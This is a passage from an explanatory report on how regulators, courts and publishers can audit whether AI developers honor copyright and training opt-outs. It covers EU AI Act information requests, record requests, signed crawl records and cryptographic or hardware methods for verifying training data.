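The opt-out had some effect, since 27 of the 30 ordinary accounts sent an identifier and only 12 of the 30 opted-out ones did. McNemar's test measures whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 13 pairs whose accounts behaved alike and looks at the other 17. If the opt-out did nothing, the account that sent the identifier would be equally likely to be either one, as with a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 1, in either direction, is:

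```
p = 2 × (1 + 17) / 2^17 = 36 / 131,072 ≈ 0.0003
```

The retailer still missed 12 of 30 opt-outs, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 58%, though it could cite this result as proof that its opt-out works. The auditor should look for a pattern in the failures. If half the pairs used the retailer's phone app and accounted for 11 of the 12 failures, the app is probably not applying a setting that the website applies.

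Advertisements would give a much less certain answer. If every account browsed tents and the auditor then counted advertisements for camping gear, the ordinary account might see more of them in 17 pairs and the opted-out account in 9, with 4 pairs tied. The same coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 17%, so the auditor could not say whether the opt-out made any difference. Copies of the account data might mislead the auditor, because the retailer could truthfully report all 30 accounts as opted out while the app kept sending the identifiers of 11 of them.

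Finding no difference may also reveal little about how a retailer handles opt-outs. Hausladen and colleagues found that some sites already show an opt-out before they receive any signal. If neither half of the pairs sends an identifier, the retailer may share nobody's data. In the example, three ordinary accounts sent nothing and may have been wrongly excluded, though few customers would complain about this.

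### Objections to training

Comparing matched accounts is a poor way to test whether Meta honors objections to AI training. An auditor could open pairs of accounts, post publicly from all of them and object to training from one account in each pair. The posts are on Meta's servers either way, so training on them would cause no extra traffic in the user's browser. The ads shown to each account would not reveal it either, and a copy of the account's data would normally list the posts without showing which ones Meta had put into a training corpus.

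The auditor could plant a random string in each account's posts, as a newspaper can in its articles. But unless a later model had learned the strings from the other accounts, the absence of the objectors' strings would not show that Meta had excluded their posts. Freshfields counts technical de-identification among Meta's privacy safeguards, and the better Meta removes identifying details from posts, the harder it is to find one person's data in the corpus afterwards.

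Someone who objected in July 2025 may have had her posts in a dataset that Meta assembled in May. It is debatable whether Meta then has to do anything about the existing model, as with a late copyright opt-out.

The evidence that would settle most of these cases is in Meta's own files. A data protection authority could draw 300 objectors at random and search for each one's account number in the training data assembled after they objected. This would require a version of the data that still included account numbers, if Meta had kept one. The search would find the objectors' own posts, but not a friend's photo with one of them in the background.

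## Obtaining records from the developer

Searching a developer's files for reserved articles requires legal authority. For the EU's copyright opt-out, the European Commission mainly holds that authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand records from providers of general-purpose AI models and fine them for refusing. A rightholder can also ask a court to order disclosure, but courts usually expect some evidence first.

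### From informal talks to a fine

The European Commission's AI Office begins with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. That guidance concerns the most advanced models, but the first copyright requests followed the same pattern.

The first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires providers to draw up, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. An auditor of opt-outs needs the additional information because the required documentation does not include crawl logs. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

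The AI Office can also test the model itself. To check compliance, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows this only if the information the Office received was insufficient and it has consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Office may request, including source code, the model's parameters and whatever access the provider's own employees have. The list doesn't mention training data, so for opt-outs the Office relies mainly on the information request, with testing as a backup.

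Evaluations could still help with planted strings. With access to a model's probabilities, the AI Office could rank the string a newspaper published against the 999 the newspaper kept secret. The regulation lets the Commission require the provider to turn off any logging of the Commission's access, so the provider would not learn which strings the newspaper had used.

If the European Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading answer, even if the provider honored every opt-out.

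Before the Commission can impose a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in a reply of no more than 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, while its own staff see redacted documents. The newspaper whose server log started the case has no right to read the file, so it cannot count on the Commission's evidence for its own lawsuit.

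The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period. If a breach ended on 30 September 2026, the Commission could normally impose a fine until 30 September 2031. A request for records in March 2028 would extend the deadline to March 2033. Further steps could extend it to 30 September 2036 at the latest, unless a court case suspends the period. A provider that deletes its crawl logs after a year may therefore not have them when it needs to defend itself.

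### Amendments and older models

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers. The European Commission says enforcement for these models starts on 2 August 2026.

The amendment also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some AI systems, as distinct from models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes powers to inspect companies and to charge daily penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover. These powers cover systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Google's Gemini chatbot would probably fall into the first group. But the duty to have a copyright policy falls on the model's provider,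 so it is doubtful that the Commission could inspect the chatbot to look for opted-out articles in the training data.

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for these newer powers. Rijo reports that comments closed on 9 November and that the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to provide training summaries and, according to the European Commission, to meet their other duties under the Act. Until then, a newspaper with evidence about a model released in 2024 would do better to ask a court for the records, or to find out whether the developer reused the same corpus for a newer model.

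### The first requests on copyright

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose company represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission did not name them. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

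Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had chosen the companies because they had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. These criteria were a sensible start, but a company that had published its summary and answered the questions could have avoided a request even if its crawler ignored opt-outs every day. No fine for a copyright breach had followed by early December 2026.

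The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began, and they also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team this small would do better to request records about a few dozen sampled sites than a company's entire archive.

### What to request and what a gap suggests

| Record | What it can show | What a gap may mean |
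|---|---|---|
| Crawler configurations, with past versions | Which names, addresses and rules the crawler used on a given day | Nobody tracked the changes, or another company ran the crawl |
| Stored copies of robots.txt, with times | Which opt-outs the crawler had read before each fetch | If the crawler fetched pages from the site, it may never have read the file |
| Fetch logs, including rented browsers | Which pages the developer took, and when | If a publisher's log shows the visits, either the records are incomplete or an impostor made them |
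| Exclusion lists, with dates and reasons | When the developer began to skip a site, and why | An undated list cannot show that the site was on it before the crawl |
| Filter logs | How many documents each rule removed | The filter may never have run on that data |
| Supplier contracts and delivery records | Whether suppliers had to respect opt-outs, and which files came from them | The developer may have left opt-outs to the supplier |
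| Lists of the files used in each training run | Whether a page reached a particular model | The developer cannot show that it removed a page before training |
| Licences | Whether the publisher had agreed to the use | The developer has no proof of the permission it relies on |
| Complaints and replies | Alleged missed opt-outs and what the developer did about them | Few people know where to complain, or nobody records the messages |

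A gap in the records may have an innocent explanation, since the Act sets no retention period for crawl logs and a company may delete them to save storage or protect personal data. Still, a provider would probably struggle to show that it identified opt-outs if it kept no record of the robots.txt files it read. A gap is more suspicious if the company kept similar records for the same months or began deleting logs after a complaint.

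The auditor should also check whether the records agree with each other, because each can look complete on its own. Suppose a developer's crawl store holds 10 million pages from the sampled sites, its filter log shows that it removed 400,000, and the final corpus contains 9.9 million pages from those sites. The corpus should contain only 9.6 million, so the extra 300,000 pages either came from another source or were logged as removed but kept.

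### How a rightholder can complain

A publisher can start with the contact for rightholders that signatories of the Code of Practice have to name.

The AI Office's public complaint form can't be used to report a missed opt-out. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, and the copyright duty is in Article 53. A separate channel accepts those complaints, but only from companies that have built an AI system on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A newspaper that offers readers a chatbot built on the model might qualify, but a photographer would not. Downstream providers also have the right to comment before the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint.

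People who work for or with a model provider can report violations anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This may be the most productive route, because insiders, such as an engineer who switched off a filter, know things that publishers can't find in server logs. Rightholders with no such connection can still write to the AI Office, which can send a request without a complaint, but the Act gives them no formal role in what happens next.

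Some lawyers want rightholders to be able to enforce the Act themselves. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* argues that the copyright duty protects individual rightholders as well as the market, and that authorities could hardly keep track of every ignored opt-out. If German courts agreed, a newspaper could perhaps sue over a missing copyright policy without proving that the developer had copied any particular article. The main counterargument is that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. In September 2026 the Commission began consulting on possible new copyright measures, including on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

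### What courts can order

In an EU copyright lawsuit, a court can order the other side to produce evidence under Article 6 of the 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. The claimant must first present the evidence reasonably available to it and specify the evidence its opponent holds. The court must protect confidential information. Under Article 7, a court can order the preservation of evidence even before the lawsuit begins. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no explicit power to order preservation, so a publisher that fears the developer will delete records has a reason to go to court early.

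A claimant therefore needs some evidence to obtain more. The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which sued Google, had one unexplained chatbot answer about dolphins, which would be weak grounds for a disclosure order. A log entry showing a request from the developer's own network, or a planted string that ranks first of 1,000, would be much stronger grounds.

American courts allow broader disclosure. In the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on computers it controlled. In November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. The lawyers told the court they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI recovered most of the data but lost the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use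 it to establish where in the training data the newspapers' articles had been. An inspection order should therefore require regular copies of the inspectors' work, kept somewhere the developer cannot change them.

### Hiring audits in New York

New York City already requires some companies to commission audits of software they use. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that screens applicants with certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tools.

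In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software largely replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

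New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

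An opt-out audit could fail in the same ways. A developer that decides for itself which signals count as valid reservations can recognize very few and report perfect compliance with those. Complaints would reveal few of the missed opt-outs, since most rightholders can't use the AI Office's forms. To avoid New York's problem, the Commission could decide which signals are valid and randomly select some of the companies it investigates.

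### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Most of them hired large accounting or consulting firms. The first reports appeared in late 2024 and typically found that a company met most of its duties and failed some. The auditors gave no conclusion on several duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

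Before the law took effect, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of very rich companies would be paying the auditors, who would have a reason to keep them as clients. The law contains some protection. An auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. Fees cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses its auditor and, under the Commission's audit rules, supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

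The AI Office's evaluations avoid the worst of this, because the Commission appoints the experts. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise. The rules may leave it with few experts to choose from, since many people who understand large training corpora have recently worked for a company that builds them.

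A yearly audit that the developer pays for could check routine matters, such as whether the crawler rereads robots.txt every day. An auditor the developer did not choose should investigate suspected violations.

### Trade secrets

Developers object, with some justification, that these records reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn from a list of sources and filter thresholds how a company selects good training text, which may have taken years to work out. Supplier contracts contain prices. Detailed crawler settings could help spammers get their pages into a corpus.

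The objection that these records contain business secrets is much stronger against publishing them than against showing them to a regulator. Providers have to answer an information request, and the Commission's staff and experts have to keep business secrets. Many of the records an opt-out audit needs are also hardly secret. Robots.txt files were public when the crawler read them, and signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to publish information about their crawlers.

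For records that really are sensitive, the developer could search the corpus while an independent expert watches, and report only which of 300 addresses it contains. The expert would need to confirm that the search covered the corpus the developer trained on, for example by checking that it finds pages known to be there. A court can limit the most sensitive documents to a few named people, and the Commission can do the same when it opens its files to a provider's outside advisers.

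The European Commission can also make a company justify its confidentiality claim for each document and supply a redacted version with a short description of each deletion. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Rightholders who send evidence should also mark their own secrets in it, because the developer's advisers may read it.

After a confidential inspection, a newspaper may still not know whether the developer honored the opt-out for its articles. The Commission could at least publish how many sites it checked and how many missed opt-outs it found, without revealing how the developer built its corpus.

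### A request list for one suspected violation

Suppose a newspaper opted out on 1 March 2026 by blocking every crawler in its robots.txt file. From 3 March its pages carried a hidden string, drawn at random from 1,000. When a developer releases a model in November, the newspaper's string ranks first among the 1,000. The newspaper's log shows that the developer's crawler read robots.txt on 2 March and fetched no articles afterwards, so the developer probably got the text another way. The newspaper sends the AI Office its log, a notary's record of the strings and 200 articles published since 3 March.

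The Commission could send the developer an information request about 30 websites, the newspaper's and 29 others. Including sites without an opt-out conceals who complained and lets the auditor look for wrongful exclusions. For those sites since 1 January 2026, the request asks for:

1. the name, network addresses and operator of every crawler, rented browser service and data supplier that collected text for the model;
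2. every stored copy of each site's robots.txt, with the time of the fetch;
3. every page fetched, with the time, the visitor's address and the status code;
4. the exclusion list in force at each training run, with the date and reason for each entry;
5. what the filters did with each page;
6. the contracts and delivery records of every supplier whose files contain pages from the sites;
7. any licence that covers the sites;
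8. all complaints from their owners, with the replies.

After the developer answers the first request, the Commission sends a second one, under which the developer must search both the unfiltered and filtered versions of its corpus for the hidden string and the 200 articles. The Commission waits because a developer that knew the string could delete the pages containing it before answering the first request.

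| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's logs show fetches under another name | An undeclared crawler took reserved pages | Ask which other closed sites it visited |
| The pages came in a supplier's files | The supplier ignored the opt-out and the developer did not filter its files | Check the supplier's other deliveries for opted-out sites |
| The pages came from a site that had republished them | The source carried no opt-out | Record it separately as a copy from elsewhere |
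| The search finds neither the string nor the articles | A coincidence, or a search of an incomplete corpus | Test the model under Article 92 |

In the last case, it would help if the newspaper had planted a second hidden string, from a separate set of 1,000, and told only the Commission. The AI Office could rank that set on the developer's own model, with logging switched off. If the model had not trained on the newspaper's pages, the chance that both strings would rank first is at most one in a million. If both did rank first, the Commission would have good reason to ask whether the developer's answer was misleading, for which Article 101 allows a separate fine.

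## Signed records that outsiders can check

A developer can edit its crawl logs and exclusion lists before a regulator asks for them. If each day it published a signed code committing it to that day's records, outsiders could detect later edits, and publishers could check the entries about their own pages without seeing the rest. *Verifiable Compliance Records for AI Usage Preferences* (Reilly, 2026) describes such a scheme. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF. Reilly wrote it on his own initiative, the IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 3 February 2027.

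### One record for each page

Under the draft, a crawler's operator makes a record whenever the crawler fetches a page. The record identifies files by their hashes, or short codes. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash, so a developer that has published a hash can't swap the file behind it. The draft gives this example, slightly simplified here:

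| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Address of the page | example.com/articles/tide |
| Hash of the page as received | 9f86d081… |
| Time of the fetch | 29 July 2026, midnight UTC |
| Source of the site's preference | robots.txt, fetched an hour earlier |
| Hash of that file | 2c26b46b… |
| Preferences found in it | No AI training; search allowed |
| Use assigned to the page | Search |
| Outcome | Honored |
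| Crawler's identity | A code for the key that signed its request |

The outcome can also be that the file stated no preference, that no file was available, or "superseded". "Superseded" means that the developer used the page against the stated preference and claims some other basis, such as a licence. The developer doesn't have to say what that basis is. Reilly included this value because he would rather have developers record such cases than leave them out.

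The preferences come from the IETF's unfinished vocabulary, which has no term for a rule that simply blocks GPTBot from a site. A record could therefore list no preference for a site that opted out in the usual way. The publisher could still use the hash to show which robots.txt file the crawler had read.

### A tree of four records

Signing every record would take too much computing for a crawler that fetches a billion pages a day. The developer instead builds a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, by hashing each record and then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs only the root, at least once every 24 hours.

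Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit codes. The code for a pair is the last three digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. The four records cover one page from a bakery, two from a newspaper and one from a museum:

```
                 160                   root
             /         \
          571           921
         /   \         /   \
      412     905   268     731
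    bakery   lake  mayor   museum

3 × 412 + 7 × 905 = 7,571  →  571
3 × 268 + 7 × 731 = 5,921  →  921
3 × 571 + 7 × 921 = 8,160  →  160
```

To check the record for its article about the mayor, the newspaper needs that record and two codes from the developer, 731 and 571. It hashes the record to get 268, combines that with 731 to get 921, and combines 571 with 921 to get 160, which matches the signed root. If the developer later changed the use in this record from training to search, the record's code would become 547 and the root would become 019, which doesn't match the 160 the developer already signed. In a tree of a billion records, the newspaper would need about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

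Each signed root also refers to the one before it, so the developer can't quietly delete a day's records. The developer could still show one root to the newspaper and another to the museum. To prevent this, Reilly recommends, but does not require, registering every root with an independent public log.

### What a publisher can check

The newspaper first proves that it controls its domain. It then receives its own records for the day, checks them against the signed root, and compares the hashes of the page and robots.txt with those of its saved copies. Finally, it judges whether the developer read robots.txt correctly and whether the file allowed the assigned use.

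Suppose the newspaper changed its robots.txt on 1 March to opt out of training, but the record for a fetch on 3 March contains the hash of the old file. If the developer says it read the file on 3 March, the newspaper can show that it was serving the new version by then. If the developer says it read the file on 28 February, the record may be accurate, but the crawler relied on a three-day-old copy.

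These checks work only if the newspaper has kept its own history. Many pages carry advertisements or links that change with every visit, so the server would have to save a hash of each response. Without that history, a publisher can only find contradictions within a record, such as a page marked as honored although the listed preferences forbid the use.

The developer must also prove that it has not held back an unfavourable record. It sorts the tree by domain, which puts the newspaper's records side by side, and supplies proofs for the records just before and after them, which in the example belong to the bakery and the museum. But a hash doesn't reveal which site a record belongs to, so the newspaper would need to see the neighbouring records themselves, and the draft forbids showing them to anyone except their own sites. Revealing only the neighbours' domain names might be an acceptable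 compromise, but the draft does not propose one.

### Fetches that nobody recorded

A developer can also fetch a page without recording it, which Reilly concedes is easier than falsifying a record. The newspaper can notice the missing record if the crawler signed its request and the newspaper's server log still has it. If the developer omits 1% of its records at random, a newspaper with 300 signed requests in its log has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

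The newspaper can't notice the gap if the crawler poses as an ordinary browser, or if the developer gets the articles from Common Crawl or a scraping company. The scheme therefore works best for crawlers that identify themselves, which were already the easiest to audit. It is also nearly useless for finding wrongful exclusions, because a crawler makes no record of a page it skips.

The scheme does not show whether the developer kept to the use it recorded. A developer could mark a page for search and train on it a year later. Reilly considered recording actual use but preferred a weaker claim that outsiders can partly check. Assigning each page a single use also suits a company such as OpenAI poorly, since it may use one crawl for both training and search.

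A false record could still help a publisher. Suppose the newspaper serves a hidden string only to one developer's crawler, and every signed record lists the use as search. If that string then ranks first of 1,000 in the developer's next model, the newspaper has strong evidence of training, which the signed records contradict.

### Linking a finished model to its data

To cover what happens after collection, a developer has to prove which data it used to train a model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to do this without repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the auditor its data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Language models briefly overfit to data they have just seen, so the auditor checks whether each checkpoint has an unusually low loss on the data listed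 just before it. These tests use about 1.3% of the original training computation when they sample 1% of the data. The auditor then retrains from a few checkpoints that look suspicious.

The developer must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would change the order completely, which makes it very hard to invent a clean dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

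The method is good at catching developers that list data they did not use, but a developer that violates an opt-out uses data it does not list. In experiments with a small model, retraining exposed a segment with a 5% addition of text from another source. But modest additions to a few segments can escape detection, and Choi and colleagues write that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". An opt-out auditor can also get the reserved articles from publishers and look for a sudden drop in the model's loss on them at each checkpoint, though Choi and colleagues did not test this.

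*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) extends signed records to training itself. The software adds a signed entry to a chain for every model update, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after. It replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the listed data produced the change. Outsiders can then ask whether a given text was in the training data. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer with this software.

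If a developer secretly adds a reserved article to one update, the software has a 1% chance of replaying that update. If the developer adds reserved articles to 300 updates, the chance of replaying at least one is 95%. The method would therefore catch a developer that ignored opt-outs wholesale but would usually miss a stray article. The fast version also relies on a scrambled program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter this program, which is a strong assumption about a company with hundreds of skilled engineers.

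Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that assumption, because they let an outsider verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. But they are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, 100,000 steps would take about 208 days, and training a large model from scratch requires far more work per step. *ZKPROV* (2025) avoids proving every step by tying the model to an authorised dataset, but this does not by itself rule out training on a second, undeclared one.

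*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving the full training of a large model "prohibitively expensive" and offers a narrower proof. The developer commits to a fixed model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them without revealing the parameters. This doesn't identify the training data, but it would let a newspaper run the test with 1,000 strings on a private model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations measured in the paper took 131 seconds for a 512-token text. At that rate, 1,000 separate proofs would take about a day and a half.

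### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that records which program ran inside and what it produced. With *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a developer trains a model in such an area, and the chip signs the hashes of the model and its training dataset together. *Laminator* can also attest to any property of a dataset that a short program can measure.

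A developer could use this to prove compliance without disclosing its corpus. A program in the sealed area would compare the corpus with fingerprints of reserved articles and count the matches. The chip would sign the count together with the corpus's hash, and a second attestation would link the same hash to the finished model. If the count were zero, a newspaper would know that the developer had trained the model on a corpus in which the program found none of the listed articles. Duddu and colleagues did not build this check, but their design allows for it.

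The result would be only as reliable as the matching program. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a dataset "an inherently fuzzy concept". A program that compared only web addresses, for example, would miss republished articles. Everyone would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge attestations.

In the *Laminator* experiments, measuring and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time. But the largest model had fewer than 15 million parameters, and the 0.32% leaves out the extra time that training in the sealed area takes. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training steps on four graphics chips took 8.68 times as long on average in secure mode, mainly because the traffic between chips had to be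 encrypted. After tuning, their largest language model still took 3.03 times as long.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of only 10% to 13% on eight chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a secure-computing company, and the two studies trained different models with different software. Neither figure can safely be applied to the largest models, which need thousands of chips in many machines.

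| Method | What an outsider could learn | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Whose crawler fetched a page | One signature per request | Signature format standardised in 2024; use by crawlers still a draft |
| Compliance records | What the developer claims it read and intended | One record per page, one signature a day | One person's draft |
| Checkpoint tests | Whether the listed data fits the model | About 1.3% of training, plus any retraining; the auditor sees data and model | Experiments on small models |
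| Signed training chain | Whether undeclared data entered many updates | Up to 19% more time | Tested up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | That the developer trained on the declared data | About 1,000 times the step | Fine-tuning of larger models only |
| Secure hardware | That a corpus with a given hash produced the model | From 10% more time to several times as long | Chips on sale; dataset attestations tested on tiny models |

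### Cost, secrecy and who writes the record

Cost is a weak objection to keeping compliance records, because the records are far smaller than the pages themselves. If a record takes 300 bytes, a billion pages a day would produce 300 gigabytes of records. Under the draft, the developer publishes only the signed roots and basic details such as the number of records, and it can add dummy records to hide how much it crawls.

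The objection about secrecy is stronger for proofs of training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the auditor nearly everything.

Legal risk is probably a better reason for a developer to refuse. A record marked "superseded" is a dated, signed admission that the developer used a page against its owner's stated preference, which a rightholder could use in court. A competitor that keeps no records creates no such evidence. As long as the scheme is voluntary, it will mostly attract developers with little to hide, so regulators would probably have to require it.

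Publishers object that the party under audit writes every record. Reilly accepts this and claims only that his scheme makes false statements riskier to make and harder to erase. He compares it to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps people discover wrongly issued website certificates. The comparison is a little generous, because anyone can search those logs, but only a site's owner can see the compliance records for its pages. So photographers whose pictures appear only on other people's sites could not obtain any records about their own work.
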